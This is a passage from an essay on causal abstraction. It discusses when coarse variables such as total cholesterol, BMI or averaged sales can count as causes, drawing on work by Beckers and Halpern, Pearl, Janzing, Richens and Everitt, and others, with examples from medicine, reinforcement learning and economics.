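Beckers and Halpern also describe an election with 99 voters, in which a campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The voters belong to three groups of 33, and the advertisements affect everyone in a group in the same way. A coarse model replaces the individual votes with a total for each group, and it satisfies the condition as long as the advertisements are all that anyone can change. Suppose that someone can also set the vote of voter 3, perhaps with a bribe. The other 32 people in her group still vote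 as they like, so the bribe doesn't fix the group's total at a particular value. Beckers and Halpern say it isn't clear which coarse intervention would match it. A political scientist could therefore use the coarse model to advise a campaign that only buys advertisements, but would need a more detailed one for a campaign that also bribes voters.

Beckers and Halpern think the condition is still too lenient, because a convenient choice of ω or of the probabilities can hide real differences between the models. In their stricter version, τ determines ω. As *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates the rule, a detailed intervention matches a coarse one only if τ maps the detailed states that fit the first to exactly the coarse states that fit the second. By this rule, setting LDL to 140 and HDL to 50 sets the total to 190, but setting only LDL doesn't set the total to anything.

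### Who decides what is allowed

Whether this makes causes relative to agents depends on how the allowed interventions are chosen. Beckers and Halpern allow the interventions we care about, for whatever reason, such as those under our control. *Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many Variables* (2021) describes the allowed interventions as "feasible or meaningful". What is feasible depends on who is acting, but an intervention can be meaningful even if nobody could carry it out.

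*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) uses the set differently, to keep only the interventions that have a coarse counterpart. Leaving out the bribed voter is reasonable, since the coarse model doesn't include individual votes. But someone who liked the first equation in the table could stretch this idea to leave out the HDL treatment because its result contradicts the equation. The equation would then pass the test only because they had excluded the evidence against it.

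*Neural Causal Abstractions* points out that the fewer interventions we allow, the weaker the connection between the two models. Jørgensen and colleagues note that in the extreme case, where the agent can only leave things as they are, every causal model that fits the undisturbed data is valid. For a patient who can't change her cholesterol, all three equations in the table would be correct.

For an agent with only one action, Heckerman and Shachter's definition allowed no causes, while this test accepts models that contradict each other. I think this means the test is too weak for such an agent, because a rise in her total cholesterol through LDL would still increase her risk, whether or not she could cause that rise.

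Beckers and Halpern also define *strong abstraction*, which considers all potential interventions in a model, not only the allowed ones. Total cholesterol fails this test whatever treatments are available. Strong abstraction therefore provides a standard for coarse variables that doesn't depend on anyone's abilities, but many everyday variables would probably fail it.

### When even the direction varies

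In the cholesterol example, the available treatments determine how much the risk changes and whether it rises or falls. With other coarse variables, the available actions can also determine which variable is the cause. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2024) give an example with two averages in *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions*. To give the variables names, suppose a company has two shops. In the first, every extra dollar of advertising brings in a dollar of sales. In the second, the owner sets the advertising budget equal to sales, and the advertising has no effect on sales.

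A manager who can act only in the first shop spends $200 more on advertising there. Sales there also rise by $200, so average advertising and average sales across the two shops each rise by $100. If she closes the shop early one day, sales fall but advertising doesn't. She concludes that average advertising causes average sales. A manager who can act only in the second shop finds that both averages rise when he brings in more sales with a discount. When he changes the advertising budget directly, only average advertising changes. He concludes that average sales cause average advertising.

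Both are right about what they can do, and they would agree about everything if they discussed the shops separately. They disagree only because "average advertising" refers to both shops at once. As with gender and breast cancer, more precise variables remove the need to say who is acting.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia define a cause relative to a list of elementary actions, and their definition applies to total cholesterol only for some lists. Suppose the list contains a drug that can raise or lower LDL and a blood thinner that changes the risk without affecting cholesterol. The LDL drug changes the total but preserves its relation to the risk, and the blood thinner changes that relation but not the total, so total cholesterol counts as a cause of the risk. If we add a drug that can raise or lower HDL, the definition no longer applies, because this drug changes both the total and its relation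 to the risk.

The available actions do not alone determine which variable is the cause. In another of their examples, someone can add rabbits to a hutch, provide more food or give the rabbits an appetizer. If there is plenty of food, adding rabbits increases the total amount eaten but not the amount each rabbit eats, while the appetizer increases both. By the definition, consumption per rabbit then causes total consumption. If food is short, adding rabbits reduces each one's share but leaves the total unchanged, while providing more food increases both, so total consumption is the cause. The person has the same three actions in both cases, but the amount of food reverses the direction of causation.

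Janzing and Garrido Mejia also apply the definition to a cigarette machine. In each sale, inserting the money causes the packet to come out. But over a whole day, persuading smokers not to buy reduces both the number of packets sold and the money taken, while a small price increase changes only the money. The definition therefore makes the number of packets the cause of the money, the reverse of the order in each sale. A critic could reply that the number of customers causes both, and that the definition gives this answer only because nobody included that variable.

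Which variable counts as the cause depends on which actions count as elementary. Janzing and Garrido Mejia distinguish changes that need only one elementary action from changes that need several coordinated ones. Suppose a child releases a ball on a sloping track, and sensors further down measure its speed. An older child will choose higher starting points, which does not change how speed depends on height. Moving the sensors changes how speed depends on height but not where the child releases the ball. To change the speeds without changing how height can be predicted from speed, someone would have to alter both the starting points and the sensors in a carefully matched way. The elementary actions therefore suggest that height causes speed.

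This works well for a ball on a track, where the parts are in different places, but it is harder to apply to economics. Janzing and Garrido Mejia ask which political measures that affect a country's gross national product should count as interventions on that variable alone. Eagle (2023), in *Causal Fictionalism*, makes the related point that we can define a variable whose value depends on conditions across a vast region of space and time, but no local experiment could set it to a value of our choice.

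### Actions as changes to the whole state

Cohen (2022), in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, asks when a robot's action counts as an intervention. His example is a robot with an arm and a camera that plays with dominoes. He starts with the physical state of the whole system, before anyone has divided it into variables, and treats each action as a function from states to states. Running a policy for a while also takes the system from one state to another, so a policy can count as an action too. After the robot acts, a process such as the fall of the dominoes produces an outcome.

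A simplified model has to satisfy two equations. Let s be a detailed state, a an action and p the process, and let a′ and p′ be the simplified versions of a and p. If x simplifies states and y simplifies outcomes, then for every state and every action in the model,

x(a(s)) = a′(x(s))
y(p(s)) = p′(x(s)).

The first equation means that acting and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying and then acting. The second means that the same is true of running the process.

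In this framework, raising LDL by 10 and raising HDL by 10 are different functions. "Raise the total by 10" doesn't describe an action until someone specifies what happens to LDL and HDL. Cohen says this completely removes the ambiguity that Spirtes and Scheines found, but he admits that the framework is impractical for most scientific uses of causal models because scientists rarely know the detailed state.

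His second equation also imposes a requirement that the condition about allowed interventions does not. A patient with levels of 130 and 50 and another with levels of 140 and 40 both have a total of 180, but the invented formula gives them risks of 30 and 60. A model that keeps only the total therefore fails even before anyone is treated. It would succeed if every patient started at 130 and 50 and changed only through the diet, because the total would then determine both levels. So the model's validity depends on which states can occur as well as on which actions are available.

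Cohen uses the dominoes to explain what a mechanism is. If one domino stands right behind another, the fall of the first predicts the fall of the second. This prediction still holds if the robot removes dominoes elsewhere or starts the chain at a different point, but not if it puts a barrier between the two. A prediction from the first domino to the tenth is less robust because removing any domino between them can make it fail. Cohen calls a rule for predicting one variable from others a mechanism if it still holds after many other actions. An action is a *surgical intervention* if it replaces exactly one mechanism with a new one.

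Which rules count as mechanisms therefore depends on the list of actions. The rule "risk = total − 150" holds for every treatment that changes only LDL, but fails once the list includes HDL treatments. But whether an action breaks a given rule is a physical fact about that action, and two robots with different arms could agree about all these facts. Cohen would also include actions that no available policy could carry out, such as removing the moon to see what would happen to the tides. He leaves open which of these imaginary actions to admit, and suggests that perhaps only physically possible ones matter.

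### What counts as changing the total

Jørgensen and his co-authors use total cholesterol to show how an experiment could refute a causal model. In their simplified example, LDL and HDL levels vary independently around an average, and a heart disease score equals 2·LDL − HDL plus noise. People whose total is one point above average have, on average, half a point more LDL and half a point more HDL, so their disease scores average 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 points higher. A researcher who sees only totals and disease scores might conclude that each extra point of total cholesterol raises the disease score by half a point.

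Suppose someone then raises everyone's LDL by one point. The researcher's model predicts that the score will rise by 0.5, but it rises by 2. Even someone who doesn't know that there are two kinds of cholesterol can see that the prediction failed. If the only available treatments raised LDL and HDL by equal amounts, the model would pass every test. Adding the LDL treatment to those available makes the model invalid.

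The researcher can escape as Sofia did in the invented dialogue, by saying that the treatment also changed how the disease depends on the total. Jørgensen and his co-authors show how hard it is to rule this move out in general. They list four reasonable rules for deciding which intervention an action carries out:

1. If an action has exactly the results that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
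2. An action does not count as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
3. Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions we are considering.
4. An action that creates new dependencies between the variables, beyond those the model's arrows allow, is not an intervention.

They prove that anyone who accepts all four rules has to count an action as an intervention exactly when its results match the model's prediction, at least for actions that change anything. Sofia protected her prediction this way, so we have to give up at least one of the rules.

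One option is to give up the first and count only interventions that cut a variable off completely from its usual causes. The researcher then can't blame a subtle change in how disease depends on the total, so the LDL treatment refutes the model. But some sensible models also fail if the set of actions is large enough to include one that cuts off one variable completely and another only partly.

Another option is to count only the simplest action that would change the variable as intended. Jørgensen and his co-authors imagine someone who never exercises and wonders how a week of smoking on holiday would affect his heart. A study that paid similar people to smoke would not answer his question if they also began to exercise hard to compensate. This option rules out that combination because smoking and exercising is not the simplest way of taking up smoking.

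This seems right, but it requires a measure of simplicity, and whether a model is valid can depend on the measure. In another of their examples, a person can go to any of six places, three on the left and three on the right. On the left, the middle place gives a reward of −1 and the other two give +1. In a coarse model, going left gives +1 with probability 2/3. If the simplest way of going left is the least specific one, which is to pick one of the three places at random, the model is correct. But if the simplest way is the one that takes the fewest steps, the person will always go to the middle place, which is the nearest, and get −1.

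Jørgensen and his co-authors insist that the measure must come from outside the model, because otherwise the reasoning becomes circular again. They doubt that it is always enough to rely, as scientists often do, on a shared sense of what a proper experiment looks like. This is particularly doubtful when a language model proposes the experiments and a person carries them out, since the two may make different unstated assumptions.

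### Does obesity shorten life?

Epidemiologists have long argued about a similar problem. Miguel Hernán and S. L. Taubman argued that studies of obesity and mortality don't specify which ways of changing body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height, they are comparing. Different methods might lead to different death rates even if they produced the same BMI. According to Pearl's *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), Hernán and Taubman implied that we should talk instead about causes we can manipulate, such as lifestyle or soda consumption.

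Their technical complaint is that BMI violates *consistency*, the principle that if a patient happened to take a treatment and recovered, he would also have recovered if he had taken it by choice or as part of an experiment. A person who became thin through illness, for example, might have lived longer if he had become equally thin through exercise.

Pearl replies that they have confused the effect of obesity with the effect of whatever we use to change it. In his notation, P(death | do(obesity = x)) is the probability that a person would die if nature set their obesity to x and left everything else intact. The means doesn't appear in the expression, so the effect can't depend on it. We can use the same model to estimate the effect of a diet or an exercise programme separately, if the model includes them.

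Pearl supports this with variables that everyone accepts as causes. We can't change the pressure of a gas without changing its volume, temperature or amount, but we can still say that tyre pressure affects how bumpy a ride is. Every drug or diet that changes blood pressure also has other effects. He argues that if a variable's effect were undefined whenever it depended on how the variable was changed, blood pressure would have no definite effect on any organ, and it would be hard to see why doctors measure it.

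Governments cannot simply stop people from smoking, but they can restrict advertising. Scientists still want to know the effect of smoking itself, because that effect is much the same in different countries, while the effect of advertising depends on the culture. They can then use what they learn about smoking to assess taxes, school programmes and other policies.

Diet and exercise might lead to different death rates at the same weight for two reasons, and Pearl's reply deals with only the first. The first is that exercise may strengthen the heart directly, whatever it does to a person's weight, just as the gift of stolen money affected happiness not only through wealth. Pearl's definition excludes such effects by supposing that only the weight changes.

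The other reason is that two people with the same BMI may have different amounts of muscle and fat. Supposing that nature sets BMI and leaves everything else alone doesn't solve this problem, because different amounts of muscle and fat could still produce that BMI, just as different amounts of LDL and HDL can produce the same total cholesterol. Pearl accepts that BMI is a coarse substitute for obesity. He says that many factors should ideally describe obesity, and his argument assumes that we can model their joint effect.

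I think this largely settles the argument about BMI in favour of Hernán and Taubman, and the argument about the detailed factors in favour of Pearl. People with different bodies can have the same BMI, so BMI has no definite effect on mortality until someone specifies how it changes. The full list of factors can have a definite effect, even if no diet, drug or operation could change any one of them alone.

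A deeper disagreement remains over whether states that nobody can manipulate, such as being obese or being black, can have causal effects. In 2016 Hernán still denied that they could. Tyler VanderWeele's less strict test requires the state of the universe and the laws of nature to determine a unique outcome for the hypothetical change. But he pointed out that a different temperature in a town might require different wind, air pressure and temperatures in nearby towns. Pearl holds these fixed and changes the temperature alone. He can do this in a model whether or not it is possible in the world, so what he counts as a cause doesn't depend on what anyone can do. But the model must already specify how everything would respond to a change that may never occur by itself.

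Pearl also argues that even people who care only about what they can manipulate need to know the effects of things they can't. If someone offers to sell you a drug that reduces obesity, you can turn it down if you know that obesity affects nothing you care about. This reasoning works only if none of the detailed factors underlying obesity matters and the drug has no other benefits. In the invented example, a drug that raised total cholesterol by adding two points of LDL for every point of HDL would leave the risk unchanged. A patient who concluded that her total didn't matter might refuse a different drug that raised it through HDL alone, and miss a large benefit.

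More detailed variables can have the same problem. According to an encyclopedia article on cholesterol that Pearl reproduces at the end of his paper, small LDL particles contribute more to heart disease than large ones. The LDL level is therefore a coarse variable too, and a drug that made the particles smaller could increase the risk without changing that level.

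## How much of the environment the model must keep

A model of heart disease that counted LDL particles by size would still leave out nearly everything else about the patient. Omitting her eye colour is harmless because it has no bearing on her heart. Other omissions are harder to judge, because a detail that makes no difference to one set of choices can matter a great deal to another. So even when every variable has a clear meaning, someone has to decide which ones to keep.

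### A valve and a heater

Suppose a tenant gets hot water only if a valve is open and a heater is on. If 1 stands for open, on and hot, and 0 for shut, off and no hot water, then

output = valve × heater.

The heater is in a locked cellar and is always on. The tenant can only open or shut the valve, so for her the simpler model "output = valve" is exact. If the landlord gives her a key to the cellar, that model is no longer exact, because she could also turn the heater off.

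| Policy | Valve | Heater | True output | Output if "output = valve" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut the valve | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Open the valve | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Open the valve and turn the heater off | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The simpler model is wrong only in the last row, but she may well choose that row. Suppose hot water gives her a utility of 1 and running the heater subtracts 0.3. If she opens the valve and leaves the heater on, she gets 0.7. According to the simpler model, she would still have hot water with the heater off and get 1, so she turns it off and has a cold shower. Anyone who searches for the best policy is likely to find policies whose value her model overestimates.

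The true outputs were the same before she had the key. While the cellar was locked, turning the heater off would still have stopped the hot water. The key changed only whether she could safely leave the heater out of her model, so the example supports the modelling claim but not the definitional one.

Even with the cellar locked, the simpler model is accurate only if the heater keeps working. If the heater fails one day in ten, opening the valve produces hot water 90 per cent of the time, and the model overestimates the average output by 0.1. This rarely affects her choice. Leaving the cost of the heater aside, she would choose wrongly only if opening the valve carried a penalty between 0.9 and 1. But suppose the penalty is 0.2 and she can see from a pilot light whether the heater is working. Always opening the valve gives her 0.7 on average, while opening it only when the light is on gives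 her 0.72. She can't calculate the benefit of that policy with a model that leaves out the heater.

### Models that give the same values

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines when a simpler model is good enough. Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn from rewards. For each action in each state, a model in this field gives the expected reward r and the probability of each possible next state. These states are conditions of the environment that the agent's actions can change, unlike the states of the world in a decision table.

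A *value function* v assigns each state a number for how good it is to be there. To evaluate a policy π, a planner repeatedly updates these numbers:

new value of s = average of [r(s, a) + γ·v(s′)]

The policy supplies the action a, the model supplies the next state s′, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same update for every pairing of a policy and a value function from those sets.

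The value functions determine which consequences count. Suppose the valve also drives a water meter, which advances by one unit whenever the valve is open. If the landlord pays for water, every meter reading is equally good for the tenant. Opening the valve then has an update of 1, whether or not her model includes the meter. If she must later pay 2 for each unit and γ is 0.9, the true update is 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, but a model in which the meter never moves still gives 1. Shutting the valve gives 0 in both models. She should now keep it shut, although her available actions have not changed.

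Grimm and colleagues prove that enlarging the set of policies or the set of value functions can only reduce the number of acceptable models. A perfect model of the environment is acceptable for any choice of sets, and it is the only acceptable model when they contain all policies and all value functions. Agents with different options could therefore all use the same perfect model, and they differ only in which imperfect models are also acceptable for them.

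But an additional policy doesn't always make the requirement stricter. If there are finitely many actions, checking one constant policy for each action is enough. A model that gives the right updates for "always open the valve" and "always shut the valve" also gives them for "open it only in the morning". The tenant needs a better model when she gains a new action, such as turning off the heater, but not when she thinks of a new rule for using the old ones. This result assumes that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, so it doesn't extend to Newcomb's problem, where the predictor responds to the policy itself.

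If an agent has only one policy, and that policy always takes the same action, a model can match every value function no matter what it predicts about other actions. If the tenant could only leave the valve open, "output = 1" would be exact, and her model wouldn't need to include the valve. A model that was wildly wrong about the other actions would also match every value function, as with the patient who can't change her cholesterol.

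*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) points out that classical methods learn a model without considering what it is for, and so may spend effort on irrelevant features. One such method chooses the model that makes the observed changes of state most probable. Grimm and his co-authors compared it with their value-equivalence method on small tasks such as moving through four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. The agents collected data by acting at random, learned a model of limited size, planned with it and tried the plan in the real task. The value-equivalent models generally led to better plans, especially when the models had to be very small.

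The definition doesn't specify where the two sets come from, but one source is the agent's own limitations. If she judges states only by the cluster they belong to, she can't distinguish models that give the same probabilities of moving from one cluster to another. This restriction doesn't depend on what she can change.

### Merging by probability or by preference

Value equivalence is a test for models that someone has already built. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, propose a way to choose a model's coarse variables. They start from *causal feature learning*, a method by Chalupka and colleagues that ignores preferences. It merges two values of a cause if setting the cause to one gives each outcome the same probability as setting it to the other. It merges two outcomes if they are as probable as each other whatever value the cause is set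 to.

Kinney and Watson test it on some invented figures for smoking and age at death:

| | Before 50 | 50 to 69 | 70 to 89 | 90 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes Marlboro | 2.6% | 25% | 69.8% | 2.6% |
| Smokes another brand | 2.4% | 25% | 70.2% | 2.4% |
| Doesn't smoke | 0.1% | 5% | 94.8% | 0.1% |

Chalupka's method gives two results that few people would want. It keeps the brands separate because their figures differ by a fraction of a percentage point, and it merges death before 50 with death at 90 or later because the two are equally likely in each row.

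Kinney and Watson therefore add the agent's utilities. Their method puts the options with the highest expected utility in one group and all the others in another. It merges two outcomes only if the agent values them equally, whatever she does. In their example, the agent gets a little enjoyment from smoking but cares much more about a long life. Her expected utility is about 1,947 if she doesn't smoke, 1,772 if she smokes Marlboro and 1,729 if she smokes another brand. The method merges the two brands, since neither is best, and keeps early death separate from late death.

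Now suppose she can't quit. Marlboro becomes her best option, so she needs a finer variable that separates the brands. Losing an option can't have this effect under value equivalence, where removing policies never rules out a model. Value equivalence requires the right number for every policy, while Kinney and Watson require only enough detail to identify the best option. Their variables can be much simpler, but an agent who loses her best option has to start again, because her model doesn't distinguish the remaining ones.

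Kinney and Watson also re-analysed 13,140 weeks of wind and sea temperature data from the equatorial Pacific. Chalupka's method had found four wind patterns in these data, including one that causes the warm water of El Niño and one that causes the cold water of La Niña. Kinney and Watson applied their own method using the preferences of an imaginary agent who strongly wants the sea to be near 26 °C. They set the method to look for four groups of winds, but it found only one distinctive pattern, an extreme form of the westerly wind behind El Niño.

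They expect the objection that such a method discovers nothing about the climate and merely repeats what someone cares about. They answer that discovery always serves some goal. I don't think they need to go that far. The method uses facts about what each wind does to the sea. Those facts are the same for an agent who prefers 20 °C, and her preferences determine only which facts she can ignore.

### Which obstacles people notice

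People seem to simplify in a similar way when they plan. In the experiments in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021), participants moved a dot through an on-screen maze. They could see the whole maze, which had fixed walls in the middle and blue obstacles that changed each time.

The theory treats each obstacle as a separate causal relationship: if you try to move into it, it blocks you. A planner chooses some of the obstacles, finds the best route as if the others did not exist, and then follows that route in the real maze. The value of her choice is

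utility of the route in the real maze − number of obstacles she included.

Each step costs 1, so including an obstacle is worthwhile if it saves her more than one step.

In the first experiment, 161 people went through 12 mazes with seven obstacles each and rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. The theory predicted their ratings. To test whether people were simply noticing what was close to their path, the researchers designed other mazes with obstacles that were far from the best route but still important for choosing it. After each maze, 78 participants saw two possible positions for an obstacle and chose which was the real one. The theory predicted how accurate and how confident they were.

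Looking at a maze or moving through it could also affect memory, so the researchers showed 88 other people the same patterns for the same lengths of time, but gave them a task that required no planning. Another 80 followed a trail of breadcrumbs along the routes that earlier participants had taken. The memories of these two groups did not fully explain what the planners remembered.

Under this theory, a planner would have to plan with all the obstacles to work out which ones she can ignore, which is more work than not simplifying. Ho and his co-authors say they did not set out to explain how people find a good simplification. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people begin with an almost empty picture, then imagine moving, look a little way ahead, add whatever is in the way and gradually forget what they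 no longer need.

Chen and colleagues re-analysed all nine experiments from the earlier work. In one memory experiment the two theories did almost equally well, with correlations of 0.95 for their theory and 0.93 for the other. The difference was larger in two experiments where each obstacle stayed hidden until the participant pointed at it with the mouse, with correlations of 0.88 against 0.65 in one and 0.95 against 0.74 in the other.

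Suppose two routes look equally good at the start, but one of them is blocked further on. According to Ho and colleagues' theory, the planner includes the blockage in her model because it affects which route she should take. According to the newer theory, she includes it only if she imagines that route first. Her model then depends on the policy she is considering, rather than on all the policies she could adopt. This may be why people can plan quickly, but it also means that their simplified models can leave out information about options they have.

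### Blue wings and headache pills

The maze experiments did not ask people to judge causal statements. Kinney and Lombrozo (2024), in *Building compressed causal models of the world*, did so in six studies with 2,364 participants. They measure how informative a cause C is about an effect E by

I(C, E) = Σ q(c) P(e | do(c)) log₂ [P(e | do(c)) / P(e)],

where the sum covers all values of the cause and the effect, and q(c) is the probability of each intervention. If a coarser variable replaces C, the information lost is the difference between the two values of I.

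In one study, participants read about experiments on a fictional insect, the Bricofly. Its larvae sometimes develop blue wings, depending on the temperature of their tank. Each participant saw one of three sets of results:

| Tank | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely cold | 1% | 1% | 43% |
| Moderately cold | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Moderately warm | 70% | 98% | 70% |
| Extremely warm | 1% | 1% | 43% |
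| Bits lost by merging the moderate tanks | 0 | 0.061 | 0 |

In set 2, an average of 84 per cent of the larvae in the two moderate tanks develop blue wings. Someone who knows only that a tank is moderate has 0.634 bits of uncertainty about a larva's wings, while someone who knows which moderate tank it is has 0.511 on average. The difference is 0.123 bits, but it applies to only half the tanks, so the loss is about 0.061 bits.

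Participants rated the claim that a "moderate-temperature" tank causes blue wings and the narrower claim that a "moderately warm" tank does. They preferred the broader claim for sets 1 and 3, where it loses nothing, and the narrower one for set 2. A rival theory, that people judge a cause by how much it raises the probability of the effect, predicts a difference between sets 1 and 3, but Kinney and Lombrozo found no significant one. The analysis included 458 people and excluded another 185, some because they had failed to give negative ratings to poor causal claims, so the results describe people who already understood the data fairly well.

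The preference for simplicity is also weak. In another of the studies, only about 39 per cent of participants strictly preferred the broader claim when it lost no information. The figure fell to 10 per cent for a loss of 0.04 bits and to 2 per cent for a loss of 0.11 bits.

Lost information isn't always useful, however. Suppose a pharmacist can stock medicines that contain Reptol or Psylo, each of which comes in two types. Type 1 Reptol helps, say, 90 per cent of headache patients, type 2 Reptol helps 70 per cent, and both types of Psylo help 1 per cent. If she stocks anything that helps at least half of patients, she only needs to know that "Reptol relieves headaches". If her threshold is 80 per cent, she has to distinguish the types. Kinney and Lombrozo use the value of information to measure what she loses by not distinguishing them, just as it was used to measure how much it was worth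 to know whether the well water was harmful. They report that people's preferences among causal claims depended on this value too.

They also prove that if someone's only aim is to predict the effect accurately, and her predictions are scored by a suitable rule, the value she loses equals the information she loses. So people with less control over the world don't necessarily need simpler models of it. A forecaster who can't influence anything has reason to keep every detail that makes a difference to the outcome, while a pharmacist with a low threshold can forget most of them.

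### Questions that need little information

*Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* argues that the world, and not only an agent's preferences and options, makes some models more natural than others, because some groups of questions need much less information than others. An engineer can answer a huge number of questions about the voltages and currents in a circuit from a short summary of each component. If she instead wants to know a few voltages, the masses of a few components and the remainder when the number of protons in a wire is divided by 3, she needs entirely different information for each, and answering one doesn't help her answer the others.

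The protons are an extreme case. Even if she knew their number to one part in a billion, she would have no idea of the remainder. Adding a single proton would change the remainder, but no ordinary meter would detect a difference in the wire's resistance. She is free to care about the remainder, and a bet could give her a reason to, but her interest doesn't make it easier to find out. By contrast, anyone who learns the resistance can use it to answer many other questions.

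The essay gives no measure of how natural a group of questions is. A commenter suggested that, for agents who interact with the world roughly as humans do, it could be an objective fact that some ways of building causal models lead to better predictions. The natural questions would then be relative to a broad kind of agent. I think this is much weaker than relativity to an agent's current options, since people with very different options still use the same models of circuits.

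### What an agent must learn to cope with change

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a stronger result in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. An agent who makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to her environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. Her *regret* is how far her expected utility falls short of the best possible. If it is always zero, her decisions contain enough information to recover the true model.

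The proof is easiest to follow if the tenant can no longer touch anything. Each evening she guesses whether her next shower will be hot, and scores a point if she is right. The shower is hot 80 per cent of the time when the heater is on and, because of solar panels, 30 per cent of the time when it is off. She hears that the caretaker will make the water cold with probability q and otherwise turn the heater on. The chance of a hot shower is then 0.8(1 − q), so she should guess "hot" as long as this is above 0.5, that is, as long as q is below 0.375. An observer who sees her change her guess at q = 0.375 can infer the 80 per cent, since 0.5/(1 − 0.375) = 0.8.

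The observer can repeat the test with the heater off. The caretaker now turns it off, except that with probability q he makes the water hot instead. She should switch to guessing "hot" when q reaches about 0.286, and from that value the observer can calculate the 30 per cent. If the heater had no effect on the water, both tests would have given the same percentage. The observer can therefore infer from her guesses alone that the heater causes hot showers, and how strongly.

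Richens and Everitt use probability mixtures of this kind for every variable that affects the agent's utility. They use the points at which her best decision changes to recover the causal arrows and the probabilities, including those of variables she never observes. If she makes small mistakes, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong and some weak causal arrows may be missing. The error in the probabilities grows in proportion to her regret while the regret is small.

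The theorem assumes that a fixed set of variables describes the environment, that each has finitely many values, and that the set includes every common cause of two variables in it. The agent does not have to know or observe all the variables, but she has to cope with every *local intervention* on them, a change that replaces a variable's value in a way that doesn't depend on the others, for example by fixing or reversing it. She also has to cope with every mixture of these interventions. The utility function is known, and the best decision has to depend on what the environment is like. The agent's decision must not influence any of the variables that her utility depends on. Richens and Everitt made this last assumption to simplify the proof, and they expect the result to extend to agents who act on their surroundings.

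Even then, the result holds only for "almost all" environments. If a variable changes how widely an outcome varies but not its average, and the agent cares only about the average, she will make the same decision whatever the variable's value, so no observer can learn about it from her decisions. Such exceptions require the variable's effects on the average to cancel exactly, which is rare in a mathematical sense.

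The modelling claim is quite compatible with the assumptions about variables and changes. If total cholesterol were one of the given variables, the theorem would not show that it combines two kinds of cholesterol with opposite effects. And, as Richens and Everitt acknowledge, an agent who only has to cope with a few changes may need only part of the model. Widening the range of changes reduces the number of models that are good enough, much as enlarging the sets of policies and value functions does in value equivalence.

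Like the woman whose well was about to be buried, the tenant who can only guess needs to know what causes what, although she can't influence any of it. Richens and Everitt give a similar example, in which a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions immediately, she needs to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms, although she didn't choose the treatment.

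Richens and Everitt mean that if an agent has learned the right decision for each change, her complete set of responses is equivalent to a causal model, because any causal question that the model answers can also be answered from the responses. She must therefore know at least as much as the model contains, though she might store that knowledge in some other form.

### When the policy changes

The tenant knew when she was turning off the heater. Leaving a variable out of the model is more dangerous when nobody sets it directly but it still responds to the policy. Economists call a version of this problem the *Lucas critique*, after Robert Lucas.

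Suppose that unemployment, in per cent, depends on how far inflation differs from what people expected:

unemployment = 5 − (inflation − expected inflation).

For many years the central bank has aimed for inflation of 2 per cent, and people have come to expect it. Actual inflation has varied between 1 and 3 per cent by accident. When it was 3 per cent, unemployment was 4 per cent, and when it was 1 per cent, unemployment was 6 per cent. An economist who has never heard of expectations will find that the records fit a simpler equation perfectly:

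unemployment = 7 − inflation.

If the bank surprises everyone with a single year of 4 per cent inflation, this simpler equation correctly predicts unemployment of 3 per cent. If the bank then makes 4 per cent inflation its permanent policy, people soon come to expect it and unemployment returns to 5 per cent, which the equation fails to predict.

Expected inflation, like the heater in the locked cellar, had stayed the same for as long as anyone had kept records. But the bank could change it without being able to set it directly. Even if no available policy sets a variable, the model can safely leave it out only if none of those policies affects it, or if its changes make no difference to anything the agent cares about.

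People who have learned a simplified model may find it hard to repair. *Constructing causal stories* (Shin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants forgot or misremembered details that had been irrelevant to their goal. When those details later mattered, participants were unsure what would happen. The central bank has better records than these participants had, but it can't find the effect of expectations in them, because in every year they cover, people expected 2 per cent.
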